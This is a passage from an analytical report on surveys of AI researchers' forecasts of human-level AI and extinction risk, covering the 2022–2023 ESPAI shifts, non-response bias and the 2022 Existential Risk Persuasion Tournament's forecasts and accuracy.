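A different mix of nationalities could have had a larger effect. In 2023, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. They made up about 39 percent of those whose region was known. Even in the unlikely case that the 2022 sample had contained nobody from Asian universities, the change in mix would account for only about 0.39 × 11, or four years. Turnover in the field also looks like a weak explanation. Neither time in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on HLMI forecasts in 2023, although those comparisons covered only 208 and 229 people.

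Two other explanations are harder to measure. AI Impacts changed the order and flow of some questions between the rounds, and the FAOL result suggests that what people read beforehand can affect their answers. The people who chose to reply may also have differed in outlook between the two years, even though the response rates were similar, at 17 and 15 percent.

The answers about narrower milestones suggest that respondents were reacting to events, not just that a more excitable group had replied. Of the 32 tasks in both rounds, the expected date moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, with an average shift of one year. Seven of the moves toward earlier dates were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce about one, and none of the moves toward later dates was. The expected date for writing a best-selling novel moved about six years earlier, and the date for answering questions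 that have no settled answer moved five years earlier. The dates for folding laundry and driving a truck hardly changed. This pattern is roughly what one would expect after respondents had spent a year watching chatbots write, though the date for running a street race in a robot body also moved three and a half years earlier.

Forecasts for these tasks came forward by only one year on average, much less than the 13-year shift, because respondents already expected most of the tasks within ten years and the dates had little room to move. The forecast for the job of AI researcher, which respondents had placed much further off, came forward by about 22 years.

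Most of the 13-year shift was therefore probably a real change in what the field believed. But we cannot tell from two cross-sections whether individual researchers changed their minds. The mean probability of HLMI by a given year would rise by ten points if everyone raised their estimate by ten points, or if a fifth of researchers raised theirs by 50 and the rest kept theirs the same. The difference matters for judging whether opinion will keep moving. In the first case the whole field is responding to the same evidence, while in the second a minority has been persuaded and the majority has seen the same systems and is unimpressed.

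AI Impacts had prepared for this problem in 2022. It wrote to everyone who had completed the 2016 survey or the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, and gave returning respondents the same questions as before so that it could match their answers. But the journal paper compares 2022 and 2023 using only the cross-sections, without tracking individuals. The 2019 survey suggests that individuals' forecasts may not change in step with the field's, because the small group it matched to earlier answers gave forecasts 14 years later than before, while the forecast for the field as a whole did not move.

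### When the trend is worth more than the level

If the wording of one survey can produce a gap of 69 years, a shift of 13 may seem too small to notice. But the two numbers measure different things. Suppose that each reported date is the sum of what people believe and an effect of the wording:

reported date = believed date + wording effect

If question wording shifted the forecast dates by the same amount in the 2022 and 2023 surveys, it doesn't affect the difference between them. The measured change can therefore be about right even if the dates themselves are off by decades.

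For 2022, Grace reported an even chance of HLMI after 29 years among respondents given the fixed-probabilities form and after 46 years among those given the fixed-years form. In 2023, the figures were 17 and 34 years. Both had fallen by 12 years, leaving the gap between them at 17 years. The two forms produced different dates but showed the same shift in researchers' beliefs.

The gap between HLMI and FAOL was less stable, at 104 years in 2022 and 69 in 2023. But the expected waits both shrank by a little over a third, from 38 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 to 93 for FAOL. It seems safer to conclude that researchers thought human-level AI was about a third closer than to rely on the exact 13-year shift in the HLMI date.

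The changes between the 2016 and 2022 surveys are too inconsistent to show a useful trend, and could be quoted to argue either that researchers had grown more cautious or that they had not. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier, while the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved at least 26 years later. Only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016 and 202 in 2022. Grace and colleagues also compared forecasts for 18 narrower tasks with those from 2016, and 15 had moved later.

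A trend deserves some trust when the organizers have kept the questions, the mix of formats and the method of analysis the same, when the population is comparable, and when different wordings agree on the direction. These conditions more or less held from 2022 to 2023. The trend can therefore help a legislature choose between reviewing a law after three years or after ten, because it shows that expert opinion moved sharply in fourteen months. But a government that wants to know whether a power station will still be needed when machines do all the work needs a reliable estimate of when that will happen, and the surveys do not provide one.

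### The 2022 figures in 2023

The 2022 survey was still the latest large one when several public appeals about AI appeared and at least one government prepared for a summit. On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The UK government spent the summer and autumn preparing an international summit on AI safety, which opened at Bletchley Park on November 1.

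The survey was circulating widely when the pause letter appeared. The AI Impacts (2023) newsletter for January to March lists citations on NBC Nightly News, in a Bloomberg column and in the *New York Times*, where the columnist Ezra Klein also quoted Grace. For April to June, AI Impacts (2023) adds *The Economist*, a *New York Times* essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and a *Politico* article calling for a "Manhattan Project" for AI safety. Neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement is on these lists. The survey's figures reached many of the same readers as the two appeals, but that doesn't show that the figures influenced the signatories.

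In its newsletter for July to October, AI Impacts (2023) records that the UK government's discussion paper for the Bletchley summit referred to data from the 2016 and 2022 surveys. So did an open letter advocating an AI treaty and a *Telegraph* article about the experts advising the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, came out on October 25, when the 2022 survey was almost 15 months old and the 2016 survey was seven years old.

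Officials had some warning that such answers might be out of date, as they wrote in their own paper that recent progress had "surprised forecasters and machine learning experts alike". They also had newer advice from more than 50 experts, whom GO-Science, the government's science office, consulted between April and September 2023 for an annex on future risks. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, the summit's stated focus was misuse by hostile groups and loss of control. Neither concern depends on whether the chance of HLMI reaches 50% in 2060 or 2047, so it would be unfair to say that the summit rested on an old survey.

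By autumn 2023, the 2022 survey's date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) no longer reflected the field's opinion. We can't tell how outdated it already was in March, when the pause letter appeared, because two surveys can't show when opinion changed between them. If it changed at a steady rate, the 2022 date was by then about seven years later than researchers would have given. Opinion may instead have shifted suddenly after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 or GPT-4's in March 2023, or the public appeals themselves may have changed it. Despite the publicity about danger, the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI stayed at 5 percent.

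Fieldwork for the 2023 survey closed the day before the UK published its paper, but AI Impacts didn't release the results until January 2024, about two months after the summit. Grace had posted the first results of the 2022 survey much faster, on August 4, 2022, one day after the last responses came in. Later cleaning and recalculation changed that survey's HLMI date by only one year.

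## Who answered the 2023 survey and who did not

The best-known result of the 2023 ESPAI is that the median researcher gives AI at least a 5 percent chance of causing human extinction or something comparable. This result comes from the 15 percent of invited researchers who answered. Unlike an election poll, the survey can't be checked against a later vote, so its reliability depends on how much the views of the 85 percent who didn't answer could differ, and on what AI Impacts did to keep that difference small.

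### Four questions about the worst outcome

One question, which nearly every respondent saw, asks them to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes. The worst of these is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also got, at random, one of the three questions about extinction or disempowerment. Grace and colleagues report these results:

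| Question | Answers | Median | Gave 10 percent or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome of HLMI | 2,704 | 5 percent | 38 percent |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI | 1,321 | 5 percent | 47 percent |
| The same, through loss of control of AI | 661 | 10 percent | 51 percent |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5 percent | 41 percent |

On the HLMI question, 57.8 percent of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 5 percent chance.

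A change in a question's wording can by itself double the median answer. A reader of AI Impacts' announcement on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, pointed out that two of the answers look illogical. The median probability was higher for extinction through loss of control than for extinction caused by AI in any way, though the first is only one form of the second. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but respondents may have found a danger with a named cause easier to picture.

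The median probability given to the worst outcome has been at least 5 percent in every AI Impacts survey since 2016, but it was lower in a survey by different organizers. Grace and colleagues report that when Zhang and colleagues asked NeurIPS and ICML authors about the same five outcomes in 2019, 524 of 2,652 people replied, and the median was 2 percent. The response rate was a little higher than ESPAI's.

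### How large the bias could be

Let r be the response rate, R the share of respondents who hold some view, and N the share of non-respondents who hold it. The share in the whole population is

true share = r × R + (1 − r) × N

Subtracting this from the survey's figure gives the non-response bias:

R − true share = (1 − r) × (R − N)

Nonresponse bias is the proportion of people who didn't answer, multiplied by the difference between the average answer they would have given and the average among those who did answer. A low response rate causes no bias if the two averages are the same, but if they differ, the bias is almost as large as the difference.

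Suppose that 40 percent of respondents give a risk of 10 percent or more, which is close to the figures in the table, but only 20 percent of non-respondents would. With a response rate r of 0.15, the true share would be 0.15 × 40 + 0.85 × 20, or 23 percent, so the survey would overstate it by 17 points.

Nobody knows what share of non-respondents would give 10 percent or more. If none would, the true share among everyone invited is 6 percent, and if all would, it is 91 percent. Dominitz and Manski calculated worst-case bounds of this kind for election polls. The gap between the bounds always equals the non-response rate, here 85 percentage points. The median has no useful bounds, because non-respondents are a large majority and their answers could put it anywhere from 0 to 100 percent.

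The bounds allow for absurd cases, such as 15,000 silent researchers who all agree. A more realistic approach is to ask how much likelier worried people would have to be to answer. If they are k times as likely as everyone else, and they make up a share R of respondents, their share of the population is

R / (R + k(1 − R))

| How much likelier worried people are to answer (k) | True share giving 10 percent or more, if 40 percent of respondents do | True share giving 5 percent or more, if 57.8 percent of respondents do |
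|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 40 percent | 58 percent |
| 1.5 times | 31 percent | 48 percent |
| 2 times | 25 percent | 41 percent |
| 3 times | 18 percent | 31 percent |

If k is above 1.37, researchers who give the risk at least 5 percent are no longer a majority of the field. This would be the case if 17.5 percent of the more worried half of the field answered and 12.5 percent of the less worried half. The claim about the median researcher is therefore fragile. The weaker claim that a substantial minority of researchers give the risk at least 5 percent holds even when k is 3.

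The response rate doesn't appear in this formula, but it limits how large k can be. If 60 percent of people had answered and 40 percent of respondents were worried, k could be at most about 2, because at that value every worried person would have replied. With a 15 percent response rate and the same share of worried respondents, k could be above 10.

### The objections

Several people AI Impacts invited explained their reactions in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. He thought many of them were written from the point of view of people who already believe in existential risk, and he objected to being told to assume that HLMI will be built. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the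 invitation, as she generally ignores emails from strangers who want her to do more work. She suspected the survey attracted junior people, who get less email, and people keen to be heard. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction don't specify how it would happen.

Dietterich's refusal is the most worrying for the survey because his reason for not answering is closely tied to the answers he would have given. Mitchell's nonresponse matters only if busy people hold different views from people with more time. Van Erven's case is mildly reassuring because it shows that some people who dislike the questions still answer them. Mitchell also complained that the invitation list left out the main conferences on AI ethics. A higher response rate would not address that objection, which is about who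 was invited.

A commenter called lilly argued under AI Impacts' forum post that many AI researchers may not have opened the survey because they are not very concerned about risk, and that they would have answered differently from those who did. She noted that leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60 or 65 percent. At a 60 percent response rate, the worst-case bounds in the example above would run from 24 to 64 percent, which is still wide but excludes most of the extreme cases.

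Another commenter replied that worried people were very unlikely to be three times as keen to answer a survey about progress in AI. Groups such as academics and industry staff differed by at most about 1.5 times, and the commenter expected opinion to have no larger effect, so a reported 40 percent might really be 30 or 50. This guess seems sensible. If it is right, the share of researchers who give at least 10 percent remains large, but those who give at least 5 percent might not be a majority.

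The organizers' connections could also affect who replies. AI Impacts has received money from funders associated with effective altruism, which has made AI risk one of its main causes, and Scientific American reported that some researchers distrust the survey for that reason. Grace answers that if the funders wanted a biased result, it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on payments that reduce non-response bias. That is a fair defense of the organizers' motives, but researchers who distrust the organizers may still delete the invitation when they see who sent it.

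### What AI Impacts did about it

Grace and colleagues described the subject in their invitation as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risks, which made people less likely to respond because of an interest in AI risk. By contrast, the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* came because the event was about AI risk, and they gave far higher probabilities than ESPAI's respondents.

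Even if an invitation is vague, people who recognize the survey can decline because of their opinions. The emails gave the organizers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier rounds. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that people were becoming more likely to recognize the survey because those rounds had attracted so much attention. Dietterich compared the questions with those of "previous years", so he evidently knew the series.

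Grace's 2022 invitations provide a little evidence on how much recognition matters. They carried different combinations of logos, including those of the University of Oxford, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its alarm about AI. Every version drew responses from 8 or 9 percent of recipients before reminders. But Grace was trying to raise the response rate, not run a careful experiment, and changed other parts of the invitation too. Similar response rates also don't show that the same kinds of people responded. A logo could attract worried researchers and repel skeptical ones in equal numbers, which would leave the rate unchanged but bias the answers.

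The second measure was a $50 payment, which AI Impacts tested by offering it to 5 percent of the people on its list and nothing to another 5 percent. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organizers offered the payment to everyone. The survey took a median of 16 minutes. They also sent an announcement beforehand and at least four reminders. Payment somewhat reduces opinion-based refusal, because it brings in people who have no interest in the subject. It probably does little to persuade someone who thinks the survey is harmful, and $50 means more to a doctoral student than to a senior engineer at a technology company.

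The organizers also point out that 95 percent of the 2,778 people who answered anything finished the survey, and that on average 96 percent of those who saw a question answered it. Grace considers a worst case in which the least worried 5 percent left before the end and the least worried 5 percent of the rest skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5 percent.

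This settles the question of dropouts. Grace also argues that if many people had avoided the survey because of the extinction questions, more respondents would have quit on reaching them. That inference is weaker, because someone who has already spent ten minutes on the survey and is about to earn $50 has good reasons to finish, and the people with the strongest objections never started.

The completion rate also leaves out 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing. They could see at most three pages before they had to answer something, and only the third mentioned extinction, so most of them probably left for reasons unrelated to it. But if all 492 would have given the worst outcome a probability below 5 percent, counting them would lower the share who gave it at least 5 percent from 58 percent to 49 percent. These 492 are only 3 percent of the people who received an invitation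 and did not answer, and the rest never opened the survey.

### Comparing the two groups

Grace and colleagues looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69 percent of the average rate, and people who had studied in Asia at 84 percent.

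These differences matter only where the groups also hold different opinions:

- Industry and academic respondents both gave a median of 5 percent for extinction, so the shortage of industry staff should have little effect.
- Women gave less weight to extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of either sample.
- Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10 percent. A sample with the right number of them would look slightly more worried, not less.

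Mitchell was right that senior people were less likely to respond, but by most measures this changed the results little. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59 percent gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of 5 percent or more, about the same as in the full sample. Time in the field made more difference: the share was 51 percent among people with at least ten years in their current field and 48 percent among those with at least twenty. The claim about the median is therefore not quite true for the most experienced respondents, even before accounting for non-response.

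A survey can go beyond comparison and correct for such differences. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) shows how.

The analysts in that survey of scientists knew the field, publications, citations, academic age and earlier AI use of everyone contacted. Within each field, they estimated how likely each type of person was to respond, then gave more weight to the types who responded less often. If senior researchers answer half as often as junior ones, each senior answer counts twice as much as a junior one. AI Impacts could do something similar with the data it collected.

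Neither comparing the backgrounds of respondents and non-respondents nor weighting the answers can detect whether people declined because of their opinions. Two professors might be the same age, have the same number of citations and work at the same university. If one is worried about AI and answers, while the other thinks the subject is silly and doesn't, weighting counts the worried professor's answer more heavily to represent the other, and the bias remains.

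### People who had hardly thought about it

Grace's best argument concerns respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The survey's example for the lowest option was "I can't remember thinking about this." These people are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey to warn the world about AI, yet their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was also 5 percent. The median was 9 percent among people who had thought about it a lot or a great deal.

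This answers one version of the objection, that enthusiasts flooded the survey and pushed up the result. Answers to two other questions also show that the respondents were not mainly worried activists. Of 671 respondents, 55 percent said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Asked what speed of progress would make them most optimistic, 39 percent chose a pace faster than the current one and 35 percent chose a slower one.

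The argument is less helpful with missing skeptics. Skeptics like Dietterich have thought about the subject a great deal, so leaving out the enthusiasts doesn't make up for their absence. The argument does show that the figure holds in a group whose views gave them little reason to answer or refuse. But it is unclear what an answer of 5 percent from this group means. Someone who can't remember thinking about a question has to produce a number on the spot, and one forum commenter suspected that many people write 5 percent to mean "small chance, don't know". Grace doubts that they mean something tiny, since a person who thought the risk negligible could have written 0 or 1 percent.

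The only direct evidence on why people refuse is very thin. In 2024 AI Impacts added a link that let people say why they were declining. Out of tens of thousands of recipients, 12 used it, and 2 gave reasons connected with their views. The reasons were that such surveys encourage calls to slow AI down and that they draw attention from present-day problems. Grace takes this as a hint that perhaps 10 percent of non-respondents refuse for such reasons, and thinks even that is unlikely. If 10 percent did, all of them put the risk below 5 percent, and the other non-respondents resembled respondents, the share putting the risk at 5 percent or more would fall from 58 percent to 53 percent. If 2 in 12 did, the share would fall to just under 50 percent on the same assumptions.

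### Pressing the people who refused

In an earlier survey, Müller and Bostrom tried to find out what the non-respondents thought. They sent a questionnaire in 2012 and 2013 to 549 people in four groups, of whom 170 replied (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI, refused in terms much like Dietterich's: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire."

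Their four groups show how non-response can bias an overall average. At two conferences on artificial general intelligence, whose participants were committed to building it, 65 percent replied, and they put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 24 percent on average. In a Greek association of AI researchers, 10 percent replied, and their average was 6 percent. The published average for all respondents was 18 percent. Weighting each group by the number of people invited instead of the number who replied would lower it to about 12 percent, so differences in response rates account for about a third of the published figure. Neither average describes AI researchers in general, because the groups were not a random sample of the field.

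To learn about the non-respondents, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 11 from a conference on the philosophy of AI and 17 from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors. They wrote to each one personally, explaining that an answer would help to measure bias. Three replied. The two highly cited authors expected HLMI earlier than their group had, and the conference participant expected it earlier than the group's mean but later than its median. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but said the numbers were too small to be confident. They compared only dates, so the exercise provides no evidence about non-respondents' views on risk. It also gathered few answers from people like Dreyfus, since 25 of the 28 did not reply.

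### Why only 3 percent named extinction

A larger survey seems to contradict ESPAI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked researchers in the summer of 2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use was the most common worry in the 3,718 written answers, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Existential risk made up 3.4 percent. Adding every answer about alignment and control, disempowerment, advanced AI and unspecified safety fears would raise that share to 12 percent at most.

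The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues can't be used to check ESPAI's non-response bias, because its response rate was lower. They invited 99,516 researchers with AI-related preprints, offered no payment, and analyzed 4,260 sets of answers, or 4 percent of the number invited. They report a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started; ESPAI's would be 18 percent by the same measure. They also assume some self-selection, though it could differ from ESPAI's because their questions covered copyright, regulation and public participation as well as risk.

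The two results are compatible because the questions measure different things. Imagine 100 researchers who all think that AI is already spreading false information and who all put the chance of extinction at 5 percent. Their median estimate for extinction is 5 percent, but all of them may name misinformation when asked for their chief worry. An open question shows what comes to mind first, but not what else respondents worry about or how likely they think any of their worries is. Asking for a probability makes everyone consider extinction, including people who would never have brought it up.

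In ESPAI, respondents rated eleven possible problems over the next thirty years, and 86 percent said that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh. Later in the survey, many of the same people put the chance of extinction at 5 percent or more.

A third kind of question produces a figure in between. In a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers that Grace and colleagues describe, 36 percent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only about 5 percent of the target population took part.

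O'Donovan and colleagues offer their 3 percent as a corrective to the emphasis on long-term risk. The figure shows that extinction is not what most researchers worry about first, which should matter to someone dividing a research budget among today's problems, but it doesn't show that researchers consider extinction too unlikely to bother with. They are right that asking for a probability treats respondents as if they had special knowledge of the answer, and many of them had barely considered the question. A minister who hears only the 5 percent could easily conclude, wrongly, that the profession is preoccupied with extinction, while hearing only the 3 percent could leave the equally mistaken impression that it dismisses the risk.

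### Following up a random few

The standard remedy is two-phase sampling. The organizers run the ordinary survey, then draw a random sample of the people who didn't answer and pursue them much harder, with personal messages, telephone calls, higher payments or a shorter questionnaire. Because the sample is random, its answers can stand for all the non-respondents. They supply the missing N in the formula:

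estimated share = r × R + (1 − r) × (share among the people pursued)

Müller and Bostrom followed up nonrespondents in this way on a small scale, with 28 emails. The method works only if most of the people followed up eventually answer, since otherwise the second phase has the same nonresponse problem as the first.

Suppose AI Impacts had drawn 400 names from the roughly 15,700 people who received the 2023 invitation and didn't answer, and had persuaded 240 of them to respond. The margin of error would be about 6 points on the non-respondents' share and about 5 on the combined estimate. If 20 percent of the 240 put the risk at 10 percent or more, the combined estimate would be 23 percent, as in the earlier example. The worst-case bounds, which allow for the 160 people who still refused, would run from 16 to 50 percent instead of 6 to 91. But if only one person in nine replied, as in Müller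 and Bostrom's attempt, the bounds would still be about 76 points apart.

Paying 240 people $300 each would cost $72,000, about half of the roughly $138,000 paid out in 2023. Spending two hours on each of the 400 names would add 800 hours of work, about five months for one person. These are rough assumptions, and persuading most of the group to answer could cost more. A simpler proposal, from lilly, was to survey a random sample of about 4,000 people and pay $100 for each answer, at an estimated cost of $120,000 if 30 percent replied. With the other 70 percent not replying, the bounds would still be 70 points apart, so it is better to spend the money on fewer people.

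Money may not be enough to get more people to answer. Grace replied in the same discussion that AI Impacts had tried $100 the year before and that, if anything, it had lowered the response rate. lilly found that hard to believe and asked whether the difference was statistically significant. Grace has since said that paying some people much more than $50 would be one way to estimate the bias. A two-minute questionnaire might persuade more people than a larger payment, but people might answer a question about extinction differently when it stands alone. The organizers would also need to give the short version to some first-time invitees to separate the effect of the format from the effect of who answers.

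AI Impacts could do an easier check by comparing early and late respondents in data it already has. In 2022 the response rate roughly doubled after reminders, so about half of the respondents needed more than one request. If they were less worried than the people who answered immediately, the people who never answered might be less worried still. This would be weaker evidence than a second phase would provide, because someone who replies to a fourth email may have little in common with someone who never replies.

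A follow-up with 400 people need not delay publication, since AI Impacts took more than two months to release the 2023 results.

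## The 2022 forecasting tournament and its accuracy so far

ESPAI could mislead a government even if it described researchers' opinions perfectly, because those opinions could be wrong. One way to judge an opinion is to score the forecasts whose outcomes are known, then see what the most accurate forecasters predict for the rest. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 made this possible for catastrophic risks. Its organizers, who included the psychologist Philip Tetlock, brought together experts and superforecasters (people chosen for their record of accurate short-run forecasts). They hoped that the two groups would learn from each other and that their forecasts would converge.

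### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half experts and half superforecasters. An open call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, said the subject was threats to humanity and asked people for their views on existential risk. Self-selection is therefore at least as likely here as in ESPAI, whose invitation was deliberately vague. Among the experts, 42 percent had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

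*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the tournament worked. Participants first submitted forecasts on their own, then debated online in groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. Next, the organizers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated again before submitting new forecasts. Teams also wrote up the main arguments on each side. The tournament had 59 questions, many of which covered several dates.

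The organizers could reward accuracy on questions that would resolve soon, but they could not reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction. For dates after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those whose predictions of the others' forecasts came closest scored highest. The organizers also gave prizes for well-argued explanations.

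Reciprocal scoring assumes that if everyone thinks hard, the best way to predict other people's careful estimates is to make a careful estimate of one's own. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object that this works only if effort brings people closer to the truth and they have no easier way to guess what others will say. The results give this objection some support. Superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than experts, but only because they were better at predicting one another, perhaps from knowing their own small community well. People with high reciprocal scores also tended to give lower risk estimates, which is weak evidence that the risks are low.

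Forecasting closed on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Months of argument

The main AI question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the population below 5,000, by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor report these answers:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25 percent | 3 percent | 12 percent |
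| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38 percent | 1 percent |

The experts' median for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. The gap was smaller for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, which the superforecasters put at 2.13 percent and the experts at about four times that. Some of the disagreement about extinction was therefore over whether anything could kill nearly everyone. Several teams argued that even a hostile AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places.

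Only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question. Even if they had been a random sample, the median of the wider group could lie anywhere between the ninth and 21st ranked answers, a span nearly as wide as the range from 0.25 to 12 percent. Their figure of 3 percent is therefore much less precise than ESPAI's 5 percent, although they had spent months on the subject and ESPAI's respondents only minutes.

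The debate hardly changed either group's view. The tournament's main report, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), describes "minimal convergence" after participants exchanged millions of words. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when no result would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Those participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

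The tournament's format may partly explain why participants continued to disagree. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the debate was spread too thinly over the 59 questions and had stopped being productive after a couple of weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, tested this explanation by having 22 people with opposing views discuss only AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12 percent. After each participant had spent 50 to 100 hours on the project, the two groups understood each other's arguments but still disagreed.

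Participants in the follow-up also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might settle the dispute. They expected the best of these to close the gap by only about one percentage point. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, so they disagreed mainly about what would happen then. The skeptics' estimate rose to 30 percent, and the worried group's was 40 percent, when the question covered 1,000 years and included other disasters as well as extinction.

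### The first forecasts to come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved, out of 172 by a count that probably treats different dates as separate questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them. Its summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened on four AI questions:

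| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4 percent | 9.3 percent |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 25 percent | 7.2 percent |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5 percent | 20.1 percent |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6 percent | 2.3 percent |
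| Average | 24.6 percent | 9.7 percent |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Their median date for the olympiad result was 2035, ten years too late. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports that forecasters in an earlier contest had also underestimated AI, judging the scores it actually reached on MATH and MMLU very unlikely.

The four results are only weak evidence that the experts understood AI better. All four depend on how fast language models improved over the same three years, so a single surprise could explain them all. If we count them as one observation and use the averages, the experts gave it a probability only 2.5 times higher than the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, we could multiply the probabilities, and the experts would have given the whole set 0.2 percent and the superforecasters 0.003 percent, a factor of about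 65.

The olympiad question also resolved early only because AI succeeded. If AI had failed, the question would have stayed open and no forecaster would have received credit for it. Questions like this make fast progress look more common than it is until the questions about slower milestones resolve.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. On climate technology, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps the experts expected all technology to advance quickly, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

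Individual participants did much better than educated members of the public, but no better than two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, though it did not clearly beat extending the trend. This somewhat supports ESPAI's practice of reporting what a group thinks instead of quoting one famous researcher. But a median cannot correct a mistake that most people share, as the benchmark questions showed.

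### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The Institute found that the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The accuracy scores are therefore no reason to trust one estimate of extinction risk over another.

That result doesn't prove that skill is irrelevant, because a score over 38 questions depends heavily on luck. Suppose that only a tenth of the variation in scores reflects skill. A true correlation of 0.4 between skill and low risk estimates would then appear as 0.4 × √0.1, or 0.13. With 169 participants, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so the Institute could have missed a fairly strong relationship. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, which would reduce the effect of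 luck on scores. They consider it an open problem whether accuracy over such periods predicts accuracy on distant questions.

The benchmark results do matter for one part of the superforecasters' reasoning, their doubt that powerful AI would arrive soon. After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully substitute for human labor or had changed the economy as profoundly. Under that assumption, the 78 superforecasters who replied gave a median 1 percent chance of human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.225 percent for extinction from AI without it. Among about 20 experts, the median was 6 percent instead of 2. Superforecasters who accept that they misjudged the pace of AI should therefore raise their estimates, perhaps by a factor of four. Their estimates would still be well below the experts', and the resolved questions don't test the remaining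 disagreement.

More recent forecasts also depend heavily on how fast AI progresses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid.

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts put the probability at 9 percent and the superforecasters at 1 percent. The outcome will be stronger evidence about how fast AI is advancing than about how dangerous it is.

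### One in X

The tournament's organizers also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. When asked for percentages, they gave median estimates of 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI, close to the experts' 6 and 3 percent.

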